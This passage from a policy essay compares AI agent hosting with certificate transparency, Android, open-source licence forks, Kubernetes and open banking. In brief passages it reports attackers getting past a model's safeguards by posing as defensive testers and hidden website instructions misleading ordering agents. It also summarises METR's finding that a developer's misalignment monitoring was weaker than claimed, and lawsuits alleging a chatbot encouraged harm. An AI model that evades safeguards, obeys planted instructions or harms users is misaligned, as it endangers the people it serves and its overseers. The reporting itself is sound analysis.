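Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers designed after such incidents, makes bad certificates easier to find:

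1. Before it issues a certificate, the issuer submits it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate.
3. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a new certificate that lacks enough timestamps.
4. Anyone can search the logs, so the shop can look for certificates for its domain that it never requested.

Entries can only be added to the logs, and outsiders can check mathematically that nobody has altered or deleted one. The logs do not stop an issuer from making a mistake, and often only the domain's owner can tell that a certificate is unauthorised. But an issuer cannot keep a certificate secret and still have it work in these browsers.

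Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, largely because of these logs. In 2015 Google discovered from the logs that Symantec's staff had created a test certificate for google.com without permission. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty. Chrome withdrew its trust in stages during 2018, after Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

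In a less dramatic case, Entrust issued some 26,000 certificates in 2024 that broke a formatting rule, and was slow to revoke them because replacing them would inconvenience its customers. That June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing a pattern of such failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome used timestamps from the public logs to apply the cut-off in November, so certificates issued earlier continued to work until they expired. Mozilla also withdrew its trust, and Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

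Portability helped make these penalties possible. Certificates follow a common format, and a website can get one from a different issuer in minutes, often for free. If Entrust's customers had needed six months to leave, Chrome would have had to choose between breaking thousands of websites and tolerating Entrust. Those customers could not switch to a laxer issuer, because the browser makers apply the same rules to every issuer on their lists. With AI agents, by contrast, the shop can move its refund procedure to any host that will take it.

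This arrangement gives browser makers a lot of power, and Google both issues certificates and makes Chrome. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common requirements, has no seats for the shop or its customers. Nottingham uses the forum as an example of governance that works for a narrow function, but warns that the interests such bodies govern can capture them. Still, anyone can check the evidence against an issuer, whereas the family with the blocked mail server cannot see why Gmail blocked it.

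### What AI hosts catch

AI hosts can monitor their customers and cut them off, much as Gmail can, and structured access was meant to make this possible. The main public evidence that hosts do so comes from their own misuse reports.

In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including criminal groups and influence campaigns, since it began reporting on them in February 2024. Anthropic described an espionage campaign that November. After noticing suspicious activity in mid-September, it spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it identified them, warning affected organisations and contacting the authorities. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few.

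These cases show that a host can detect serious misuse and do more about it than close an account. But Anthropic acted after some break-ins had succeeded. The attackers had got past the model's safeguards by pretending to do defensive security testing.

No one can calculate a success rate from the reports. Forty networks might be most of the serious abusers on OpenAI's service or a small fraction of them, because OpenAI cannot count the ones it missed. Each company also decides which cases to publish. The reports show that enforcement happens, but not whether it is improving or which host is the strictest.

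### Taking a host to court

A host that polices its users can still harm them itself. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

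The states still have to prove their claims, but they could easily identify a defendant. OpenAI ran the service, set its rules and could have changed how it behaved. A court can also order OpenAI to hand over any conversations and internal documents it has kept. If the same conversations had taken place with a model downloaded to a teenager's laptop, the states might still have sued the developer, but the developer would have had no record of the conversations and no way to intervene.

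If the allegations are true, however, the harm happened on infrastructure that OpenAI controlled and could monitor. Closed infrastructure gave the company the ability to prevent the harm but did not ensure that it would do so. The lawsuits may give OpenAI and its competitors a stronger reason to use that ability, though they come after people were allegedly hurt.

### What outsiders can verify

Lawsuits are slow, so it matters whether anyone can check a host's safeguards before something goes wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has had unusually good access. It received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in order to review it (METR, 2026). In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of agents used inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February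 to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the published version left out nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 was 186 pages long and covered misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July. METR examined that judgment in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

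METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

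Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic the material for this criticism. But anyone who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic's monitoring was better than it was. Andrew Ayer could search the certificate logs without anyone's permission, while METR could see the withheld examples only because Anthropic agreed to show them.

Hosts could not simply copy the design of the certificate logs. A certificate contains little more than a domain name and a key, but the log of an AI service contains people's health worries and business plans. There is also no equivalent of a browser that rejects unlogged certificates, because an AI model's answer works whether or not it has been logged. Access controls cause a milder form of this problem for tools. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sorts what outsiders can learn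 about MCP servers into three tiers and finds that a login requirement blocks the second. The login helps the operator know its users but stops researchers from examining the server.

One compromise is to pool anonymised data. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, suggests protocols that would combine records of agent behaviour from several companies to find early signs of large failures. For example, a hidden instruction on a supplier's website might mislead the stock-ordering agents of many businesses at once, and no single business would see the pattern. Chan thinks companies have less incentive to build this than to build tools for their own customers, because customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on the wider economy. He also warns that independent researchers may not get access to the data even if companies do build shared monitoring.

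### When a banned user goes elsewhere

Removing an abuser does less good if they carry on somewhere else. Suppose a host detects and removes a share *d* of its abusers, and a share *m* of those resume elsewhere. The share still active is then:

1 − *d* + *dm*

The first part, 1 − *d*, is the share of abusers the host never caught. The second, *dm*, is the share who were caught and then started again. No host publishes either number, so the values below are only illustrations.

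| Share removed (*d*) | Share of those who resume (*m*) | Share still active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

If half of the removed abusers resume (*m* = 0.5), a host that improves its detection from 80% to 95% reduces the active share only from 0.60 to 0.525. Even a host that caught every abuser would leave half of them active. Lowering *m* to 0.4, with detection still at 80%, would reduce the active share to 0.52, slightly more than the improvement in detection does.

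The formula assumes that nobody catches an abuser a second time, which is roughly right if the abuser downloads a model and runs it themselves. If they move to another host, that host may also remove them. Suppose every host removes 80% of abusers (*d*) and half of those removed try again each time (*m*). The share that ends up active is (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *dm*), or about 0.33 instead of 0.60. Strict hosts therefore benefit from strict competitors. They would benefit more if an abuser's identity followed them between hosts, as a spammer's domain does, though an agent identifier would have no effect on someone with a downloaded model.

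The size of *m* depends partly on how much worse the alternative is. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. According to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, and cost a tenth as much. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

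A gap of this size hardly matters to someone who writes spam, because much older models can already do it. Their *m* depends mostly on whether they will make the effort to set up a new system. The gap matters more for long and difficult operations. If a break-in took ten steps in a row, a model with an 85% chance of completing each step would succeed about 20% of the time, while one with a 65% chance would succeed about 1% of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the true difference is probably smaller, but an attacker who loses access to the best model may still be much less likely to succeed.

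That protection is temporary. If open models are some months behind, an attacker who loses access to a closed model can wait that long for an open one as good. Meanwhile, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses. The delay could grow. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if new US export rules cut it off completely from Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A large open model also needs expensive computers. An abuser who rents them from a company that serves the model again depends on a host, and one who rents bare machines at least leaves a payment record.

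A low *m* can harm honest customers, because hosts make mistakes and a shop wrongly suspended for fraud needs somewhere else to go.

### Stopping harm and tracing it

A user's exit weakens a host's ability to prevent harm much more than it weakens the evidence of who caused it. Suppose a fraudster uses a hosted agent to send fake invoices from January to March. The host closes the account, and in April the fraudster starts again with a downloaded model. The host can't stop the April invoices, but it still has records of the earlier ones, including the account, payment details and network addresses. If both sets of invoices list the same bank account, the old records may help the police solve the April fraud too.

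The evidence may still be misleading or missing. The fraudster may have opened the account with a stolen card, and the host may have deleted its logs before anyone asked for them. If the fraudster had run a downloaded model on their own computer from the start, no host would have records of it, and investigators would have only the victims' emails and the bank's records. A careful criminal can plan to exploit these gaps, but the bicycle shop has no such plans and will probably use a host throughout, so in most ordinary disputes the records should exist somewhere.

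The shop's move to a less strict host shows the same difference. An £80 refund now goes through without approval, and the shop may never get the money back. But if the new host keeps a log, the owner can still find out which instruction the agent followed and confirm that nobody approved the payment.

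## Do open formats stay open?

The bicycle shop could leave its first host because the new one read the same files. That compatibility may not last. A company can put a more restrictive licence on future versions of its software, or it can leave the open part alone and move whatever customers need into its own products, as Google did with Android.

### How Google kept control of Android

In 2005 Google bought the company that created Android, and it publishes the source code of each new version. Any phone maker may copy the code, change it and sell phones that run the modified version, called a fork. But the open code covers only a phone's basic functions. It leaves out Google's own apps, the Play Store and Google Play Services, a closed program that many other companies' apps depend on.

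The closed part of Android grew over time. Google moved apps such as the keyboard and the calendar into it, according to OSnews. The research firm SlashData says Google also moved the programming interfaces that app makers need into Play Services, so companies that forked Android "can no longer take the entire app ecosystem with them". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) notes that Google did not dispute that the gap between its closed interfaces and the open code had widened for years. Apps malfunctioned without those interfaces and were expensive to fix.

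Google's contracts strengthened its position. A company that wanted to sell ordinary Android phones in Europe faced this chain of conditions:

1. It needed the Play Store, because buyers expected to find it on the phone and could not lawfully download it themselves.
2. To get the Play Store, it had to pre-install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser.
3. Before Google would sign that agreement, the company had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. This applied even to devices without a single Google app.
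4. It could also earn a share of Google's advertising revenue if it agreed not to pre-install a competing search service. Between 2011 and 2016, such deals covered more than half of the Android devices with Google's apps sold in the European Economic Area.

Amazon ran into the third condition with Fire OS, its fork of Android. Six of the largest manufacturers refused to build Fire OS devices and told Amazon they were worried about breaching their agreements with Google. Google argued that Fire OS had failed for other reasons, including the lack of the Play Store, but withholding the Play Store was also Google's decision. Forks can survive on devices whose buyers do not expect the usual phone apps. Asimov's Addendum gives Amazon's Kindle devices and Meta's virtual-reality headsets as examples.

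### What the European Commission found

In July 2018 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €4.34 billion. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), Google had used these agreements to protect its dominance in search. The Commission did not object to the open-source model itself.

It argued that people tend to stay with whatever is already on their phone. In 2016, Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who bought a Windows phone may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of pre-installation, but taste alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points.

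Google replied that Android would have split into incompatible versions without its agreements, and that pre-installed search paid for an operating system the company gave away. The Commission answered that Google could have set technical requirements for devices with its own apps without restricting other devices.

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard the case, mostly agreed with the Commission in 2022. It annulled one finding about the revenue-sharing deals, partly because the Commission had denied Google a proper hearing on it, and cut the fine by 5% to €4.125 billion. The higher court dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

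According to Asimov's Addendum, Android users in Europe have been able to choose a browser and a search app from a list since the 2018 decision, and manufacturers can pre-install competing apps without losing the Play Store. Google also started charging manufacturers for its apps. But Google had imposed the third condition since at least 2011, and the first formal complaint dates from March 2013, so the decision came too late to help a fork that needed manufacturers in 2012.

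The Commission's distinction between devices with and without Google's apps is also useful for AI agents. Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably require tools in its assistant's directory to pass a security check. But if it also barred the makers of those tools from offering them to a competing assistant, it would be doing roughly what Google did to Fire OS, and it could do so without changing the text of MCP.

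### Identity checks through the closed layer

Google is using its control of Android to require app developers to prove their identity to it and register their apps, including apps they distribute outside the Play Store. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) states that the aim is to stop "malicious actors from hiding behind anonymity". In June 2026, Google began automatically installing a new system service on most Android devices to check whether an app's developer has registered it.

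Google (2025) originally planned to require developer verification for every app on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026, but the rules that took effect there on 30 September applied only to apps from participating stores. The rules will extend to all countries from January 2027, starting with seven distributors and expanding over several months to every source of apps, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. Registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs.

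This would help against the repeat offenders who weaken enforcement by AI hosts. A fraudster whose banking app Google has blocked now needs a new identity to publish the same app under a new name. But when Pogorelec wrote, the rules had applied for less than two months in four countries, so it is too early to know how much fraud they prevent.

Critics object that Google would become the gatekeeper for software it doesn't distribute, extending its authority "beyond its own marketplace", in the words of an open letter quoted in TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*. According to the CADE Project's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*, the signatories want Google to drop the registration requirement for apps distributed outside its store. EFF, one of the signatories, warns that registration could give Google a new way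 to protect its app-store monopoly. The Keep Android Open campaign argues that Google already scans apps for malware, and that criminals can register while dissidents often cannot.

F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, said the original plan "will end the F-Droid project". According to Android Authority, F-Droid cannot force independent volunteers to register with Google and does not think it can claim their apps as its own.

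Google has since made concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification. Google has published a guide to registering apps on open-source stores, and experienced users can still install unregistered apps through what it calls an "advanced flow". By Keep Android Open's count, this takes nine steps and a 24-hour wait. The wait is meant to give people time to think if a scammer is pressuring them over the phone. The campaign's stronger objection is that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, so Google could make it harder to use or remove it without updating Android itself.

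Requiring an identity is easier to defend than requiring everyone to register it with Google. A website that one certificate issuer rejects can try another, but an Android developer whom Google wrongly rejects has no other registrar. If AI companies adopt identifiers for agents, it will matter a great deal whether an agent that one registrar rejects can apply to another.

### Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis change their licences

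Google could keep Android's licence unchanged because it controlled so much around the software. Smaller companies have had less of that control. Open-core companies give away a core program and charge for extra features or hosting. If the licence lets anyone run the core, a large cloud company can host it too and earn money from software that someone else pays to develop.

Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch, and Amazon began selling a hosted version in 2015. Elastic complained that Amazon contributed too little and confused customers by using the name, and sued Amazon over the trademark in 2019. HashiCorp, whose program Terraform sets up cloud servers from text files, said that competitors were taking its open-source work without giving anything substantial back. Redis, which makes a database of the same name, made a similar complaint about cloud companies.

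All three companies changed their licences to stop this. Elastic and Redis each let users choose between two licences. The company's own licence forbids selling the software as a hosted service. The other, called the SSPL, allows this only if the host publishes the code of everything it uses to run the service, which no large cloud company was likely to do. HashiCorp's new licence forbids using its software in products that compete with HashiCorp's, although each version becomes open source after four years.

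| Software | Licence change | Fork and first stable release | What the company did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | January 2021 | OpenSearch, July 2021 | Added an open-source licence as an option in August 2024 |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, January 2024 | Had not reversed the change when IBM bought HashiCorp in February 2025 |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, April 2024 | Added an open-source licence as an option in May 2025 |

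The forks attracted users. OpenSearch had recorded more than 700 million downloads by September 2024, when Amazon transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, though downloads are a poor measure of user numbers, as they are for MCP. The Linux distribution Fedora replaced Redis with Valkey, and Amazon priced its hosted Valkey at 20% to 33% less than its hosted Redis. The investment company Fidelity reported in 2025 that it was moving from Terraform to OpenTofu.

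The original companies survived the forks, and Elastic's annual revenue more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. When Elastic and Redis brought back an open-source option, both said that their restrictions had largely worked, because the cloud companies now maintained their own software. Redis also admitted that its restriction had damaged its relationship with its developer community. Competition from the forks probably also influenced the decisions to return to open source, but neither company's explanation proves it. Both chose the AGPL, a licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. The forks, OpenSearch and Valkey, kept their more permissive licences and did not merge back into the original projects.

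### What made the forks possible

Each company could change the licence only for new versions. The old versions stayed open, so Amazon could start OpenSearch from Elasticsearch 7.10, and the founders of Valkey could start from Redis 7.2. Both projects began with a complete program that customers were already using.

They also had people who could maintain it. Valkey was the quickest because several of Redis's main developers worked for other companies, including Amazon and Ericsson, and carried on under the new name. Its first release came less than four weeks after the licence change. Amazon had been publishing free replacements for some of Elastic's paid features since 2019, but it still needed about six months for OpenSearch, partly because it had to remove Elastic's proprietary code and branding. Smaller companies whose products depended on Terraform, such as Spacelift and env0, paid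 engineers to work on OpenTofu.

The forks had backers with money whose interests matched those of the users. A six-person bicycle shop could have used OpenSearch the day it came out, but could not have produced it. The forks therefore protected customers well against Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, but would have protected them much less against Amazon.

The original companies could still hinder the forks without changing a published format. They kept their trademarks, so each fork needed a new name. In August 2021 Elastic changed its official client libraries, the software that other programs use to connect to Elasticsearch, so that they would not work with OpenSearch, and Amazon had to publish its own versions. HashiCorp changed the terms of its public registry of Terraform add-ons to allow use only with HashiCorp's Terraform, so OpenTofu had to build its own registry.

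### Why a published format protects less

A forked program runs on the first day, but someone who forks a specification still has to write the software. Dragonfly, for example, is a database written from scratch to accept the same commands as Redis. It became public in May 2022 and reached version 1.0 ten months later, not counting the work before its release. Valkey, which started from Redis's code, needed less than a month. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Dragonfly's makers also wanted to outperform Redis, but they did have to rebuild behaviour that Valkey's developers could copy.

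Programmers can also use existing software to settle questions that a specification leaves open. If two of them disagree about what a Redis command should do with an empty list, they can run the old version to find out. When two products treat the same agent skill differently, however, there is no agreed program to check them against.

Agent protocols have some advantages over a bare format. MCP comes with open-source kits for building clients and servers, and Goose, an open-source agent that Block donated to the Agentic AI Foundation, can act as an MCP client. If Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped MCP, other companies could keep this software running. Coding agents are also making it cheaper to write new software from a specification, so a format's lack of open-source software should matter less over time.

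None of this would replace the model. If the shop's supplier relied on Claude and Anthropic stopped supporting MCP, a fork of the protocol would preserve the supplier's connections to its tools, but Claude would need an adapter to use them. The supplier could write the adapter or change models. Elasticsearch's users were in a stronger position because the program they forked was the search engine itself.

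### Kubernetes and the right to a name

Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many computers, is the most encouraging example. Google released it in 2014 and a year later gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a new body under the Linux Foundation. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell hosted versions, so each had a reason to add private features that would lock customers in. In an interview quoted by Asimov's Addendum, the Linux Foundation's Jim Zemlin cited Kubernetes as evidence that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control".

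Merit had help from a conformance test. CNCF started its certification programme in November 2017 with 32 products, and it works like this:

1. A company runs an open-source test suite on its version of Kubernetes. The tests start sample programs, change them and check that standard commands have the expected results.
2. The company submits the results and logs in a public GitHub repository.
3. CNCF reviews them. If the product passes, the company may use the "Certified Kubernetes" mark and put Kubernetes in the product's name.
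4. The company has to certify a newer version at least once a year to keep the mark.

Customers can run the same tests themselves, so they do not have to take the company's word or CNCF's. The penalty is also well chosen, because a cloud company that breaks compatibility can still sell its product but may no longer use the name that customers search for. CNCF can impose this penalty because the Linux Foundation owns the trademark. Elastic and Redis owned their names, so the forks of their software had to take new ones, even though a customer might have considered the forks truer to the original.

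Certification covers stable core features but not each cloud's storage, networking or login systems, so a company that relies on Amazon's versions of those still has to rebuild them to move to Google. Most certified products also run largely the same open-source code, which helps them behave alike. Agent products, by contrast, have different models and harnesses, so a test that checked only their messages would miss most of the differences that matter.

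An agent programme could test some things that the protocols leave open, such as whether a client waits for human approval before acting. A tester could connect the client to a dummy refund tool, ask for a £60 refund, and record whether the client paused for approval and whether the call appeared in a log. A host might switch approval off after passing, so someone would have to repeat the test on the live service. A customer comparing suppliers would still learn more from this test than from the words "supports MCP".

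### Who controls the agent protocols

The Linux Foundation is also the home of the Agentic AI Foundation, which started with three projects in December 2025 and had ten by late October 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists the seven newcomers:

- A2A, which joined in August.
- Agent Skills from Anthropic, Open Responses from OpenAI, OpenEnv (environments for training agents) from Hugging Face, and OpenSandbox (isolated spaces for running an agent's code) from Alibaba. Goodtech (2026), in *Standards ouverts pour les agents IA*, reported the transfer of these four in October.
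- agentgateway and Agent Router, which manage the traffic between agents, models and tools.

The change to Agent Skills matters most for the bicycle shop, because Anthropic had been the format's only steward until then. The foundation's page still links to the project's code in Anthropic's GitHub account, perhaps only because nobody has moved it yet.

Most of the money comes from companies that sell agents or the services around them. The eight platinum members, the top tier, paid $2.8 million in total. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) also named 18 gold members at its launch, including IBM, Salesforce and Shopify, and 23 silver members. At the $200,000 fee that The Stack reports, the gold members would pay $3.6 million in total, more than the platinum members. Yet each platinum member gets a seat on the governing board and full voting rights, while a gold member may only nominate someone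 for a shared seat.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The foundation's budget, members and new projects | The governing board |
| Changes to MCP | The project's Core Maintainers, subject to a veto by its two Lead Maintainers |
| Changes to A2A | The project's own technical steering committee |
| Use of the trademarks | The Linux Foundation, which owns them |
| How Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini uses the protocols | The company that makes it |

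Paying members therefore cannot vote a change into MCP. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally", which is a fair description of the board but less so of MCP's Lead Maintainers. MCP's maintainers serve as individuals, while A2A's committee in 2025 consisted of representatives of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. A2A's system makes it harder for one company to dominate, but gives each company's commercial interests a formal place in the discussion. Kubernetes combines some of the advantages of both approaches by limiting how many members of its steering committee may work for the same employer.

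No part of this structure represents small customers. Shopify or Salesforce may sometimes want the same things as the bicycle shop, such as cheaper models or better exports, but both also sell services that the shop might want to leave.

The clearest gain is that Anthropic no longer controls the MCP trademarks, so it can't change the terms and keep the name, as Elastic did with Elasticsearch. If Anthropic fell out with the other maintainers and started its own version, it would need a new name.

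### Control of the text and control of the leading product

A2A Protocol's announcement says that neutral governance protects A2A "from single-vendor constraints" and lets engineers build without platform lock-in. The first claim is reasonable for the specification, but the second does not follow, because contracts and closed services locked in Android's phone makers even though its source code stayed free to copy.

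Asimov's Addendum points to an early example in MCP. A few days before Anthropic donated the protocol, it released features that help a model search a large set of tools and learn from examples of their use. Both make MCP more efficient, but Anthropic added them to its own developer kit, not to the protocol. The features were still in beta, and Asimov's Addendum doubts that Anthropic meant to gain an advantage over other clients. It is normal to try an idea in one product before asking everyone to adopt it. But if Claude handled 500 tools well and a competitor following the same specification handled only 50, customers with many tools would choose Claude and then find it hard to leave.

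A foundation that maintains an open format has little power over private features in the leading product. If it refuses to add a feature to the standard, the feature stays private and the leading product keeps its advantage. If it adds the feature, competitors benefit, but the leading product's maker gets to set the direction for everyone. Adding it is usually better for customers, provided the specification is complete enough for others to build the feature too.

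Asimov's Addendum somewhat overstates the case when it says, "Control the builders, and you control the standard." Redis had more influence over its developers than any foundation did, yet many of them left within days of the licence change. They could leave because the code was open and other companies were ready to pay them. Developers who build on a hosted agent service would lose the software that runs their agents if they left, so they are more likely to put up with a bad change.

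### Signs of capture

In these cases, several warning signs appear before the published text changes, or when it never does. The last column describes what each sign might look like among agents.

| Sign | Where it happened | What to watch for in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that customers need move from the open part to a closed one | Android, with Google Play Services | Long tasks or memory that work only in one provider's hosted service |
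| A company supplies a must-have product only to those who accept limits on their other products | Android, with the ban on unapproved forks | An assistant's directory that excludes tools also offered to a competitor |
| One company can change the licence or the rules alone | Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis | A format with a single corporate steward, as Agent Skills had until October 2026 |
| Official software rejects compatible alternatives | Elastic's client libraries | A developer kit that connects only to its maker's servers |
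| A shared directory starts to serve one product | HashiCorp's registry | A registry of tools that other companies' agents may not use |
| A competitor decides who may take part | Android developer verification | One AI company that keeps the list of accepted agents |

The licence changes were the easiest to see and the quickest to remedy, since all three forks were running within six months. Google's agreements did more lasting damage because outsiders could not find them in the source code and no manufacturer could risk being the first to refuse. A customer who checks only the licence of an agent format would miss a similar agreement between an AI company and the makers of popular tools.

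A private feature doesn't always mean that a company is closing a format. OpenAI's Apps SDK looked like the start of a private version of MCP until OpenAI adopted the shared extension. A private feature's status after its first year is better evidence. If other products can offer it by then, the company was probably experimenting. But if customers depend on it and nobody else can build it, the format is mostly closed in practice.

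The bicycle shop cannot follow the politics of ten projects, but it can test whether switching products is still practical. Once a year it could load its instruction file and skills into a competing product, connect a test account and run a few dozen old returns. If that takes an afternoon one year and two weeks the next, some part of the system has become less open, even if the specification is still open.

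## Can law secure both portability and accountability?

If the bicycle shop's yearly test shows that leaving has become harder, the shop can complain to its host or pay for the extra work. A legislature can go further by giving customers a right to move their data and setting a standard of care for every host. European law did something close to this for bank accounts, which makes open banking the best precedent for AI.

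### How Europe opened bank accounts

Suppose the shop wants its accounting program to read its bank balance. In the past, the owner typically gave the program the bank password. The program logged in as the owner and copied the information displayed, a practice called screen scraping. The bank could not easily distinguish the program from a thief using the owner's password.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in January 2018, requires banks to admit licensed firms if the customer agrees. Some of these firms only read account data, while others also start payments. PSD2 covers businesses as well as individuals, unlike the GDPR's right to portability, and the UK kept its version after leaving the EU. Access works like this:

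1. The firm applies to a national regulator, which checks its security and its insurance. A firm that only reads data goes through a lighter procedure than one that starts payments.
2. An approved issuer gives the firm a digital certificate that states its name, its licence number and what it may do.
3. The firm presents the certificate to the bank, which cannot insist on a contract first.
4. The owner approves the connection with two proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone.
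5. The firm can fetch data whenever the owner asks for it, and up to four times a day without being asked.

A bank may refuse a licensed firm only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. No such rule governed the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity had no licence, and Amazon did not have to justify its refusal to anyone.

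PSD2 also settles who pays first when a payment goes wrong. If €300 leaves the owner's account through a payment app without permission, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if the app caused the problem. The bank can then recover the money from the app, which has to prove that its own part of the payment worked properly. The owner doesn't need to find out which company was at fault. In the order for 400 brake sets, by contrast, the shop would have had to collect logs from three companies before it could argue about the bill.

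Every bank and payment firm in the EU must follow the rule requiring two proofs of identity, so customers cannot escape this standard of care by switching providers. The rule exempts some small and low-risk payments. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times as high when the other party to a payment was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. International payments are riskier for other reasons too, so the rule probably explains only part of the difference.

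### Where open banking fell short

The UK has had some of the best results. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the British standards, reported more than 15 million users in July 2025. Besides applying PSD2, the UK had ordered its nine largest banks to fund and use a common interface. PSD2 did not prescribe one, so a firm operating across the EU had to deal with several standards and many banks' own variations.

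Some banks complied in ways that discouraged customers. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority listed practices it considered obstacles, such as making customers type in their account number before they could connect an app. Regulators had also created an obstacle by requiring customers to prove their identity again every 90 days or lose the connection. The EU extended the interval to 180 days in 2023. A check that protects an account also gives people a reason to stop using a rival service, and regulators had to learn from experience how often to require it.

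Fraudsters also adapted, by tricking customers into sending money themselves. Because the customer has authorised the payment, PSD2's refund rule generally does not apply. Since October 2024 the UK has required payment firms to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, and the sender's and recipient's firms split the cost. The scheme covers businesses as small as the bicycle shop.

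Neither rule would have helped with the brake sets, because the shop had authorised its agent to buy and no fraudster was involved. A law for AI agents would have to specify whether a customer who authorises an agent has authorised everything it does, or only what falls within the £800 limit.

### The American dispute over fees

US law gives consumers a right to their financial data, but there is little enforcement. The right comes from Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued detailed rules in October 2024. Banks were to begin complying in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rules, finding that they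 probably exceeded the agency's authority. State officials might still try to enforce them, since the order binds only the CFPB.

The 2024 rules generally prohibited banks from charging for access. The CFPB reopened them in August 2025 with *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), and JPMorgan Chase negotiated fees before the CFPB reached a decision. According to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025), by November the bank had agreed fees with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, the intermediaries that handle more than 95% of the requests outside apps make for its customers' data. So although thousands of apps use open banking, nearly all of their requests to the largest American bank go through four companies.

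JPMorgan has a reasonable complaint about volume. It received 1.89 billion requests in one month. American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* cites people familiar with the deal who put the fee at a fraction of a cent per request. At a tenth of a cent, that month's requests would have cost about $1.9 million. Customers directly trigger only about 13% of the requests the bank receives, according to Tearsheet's *Open banking's paywall era*. Apps make the rest in the background, and Europe limits this kind of traffic to four requests a day.

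Even a small fee can matter. Baker Donelson's *Three Things Non-Bank Mortgage Lenders Should Watch in the 1033 Rewrite* warns that the cost could grow when a mortgage lender's request passes through several intermediaries, and that the law leaves unclear whether the CFPB could cap the price. If it can't, a bank could use high fees to weaken a competitor without refusing it access. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025) reports that banks and financial technology companies both cited JPMorgan's fees in their letters to the CFPB but drew opposite conclusions.

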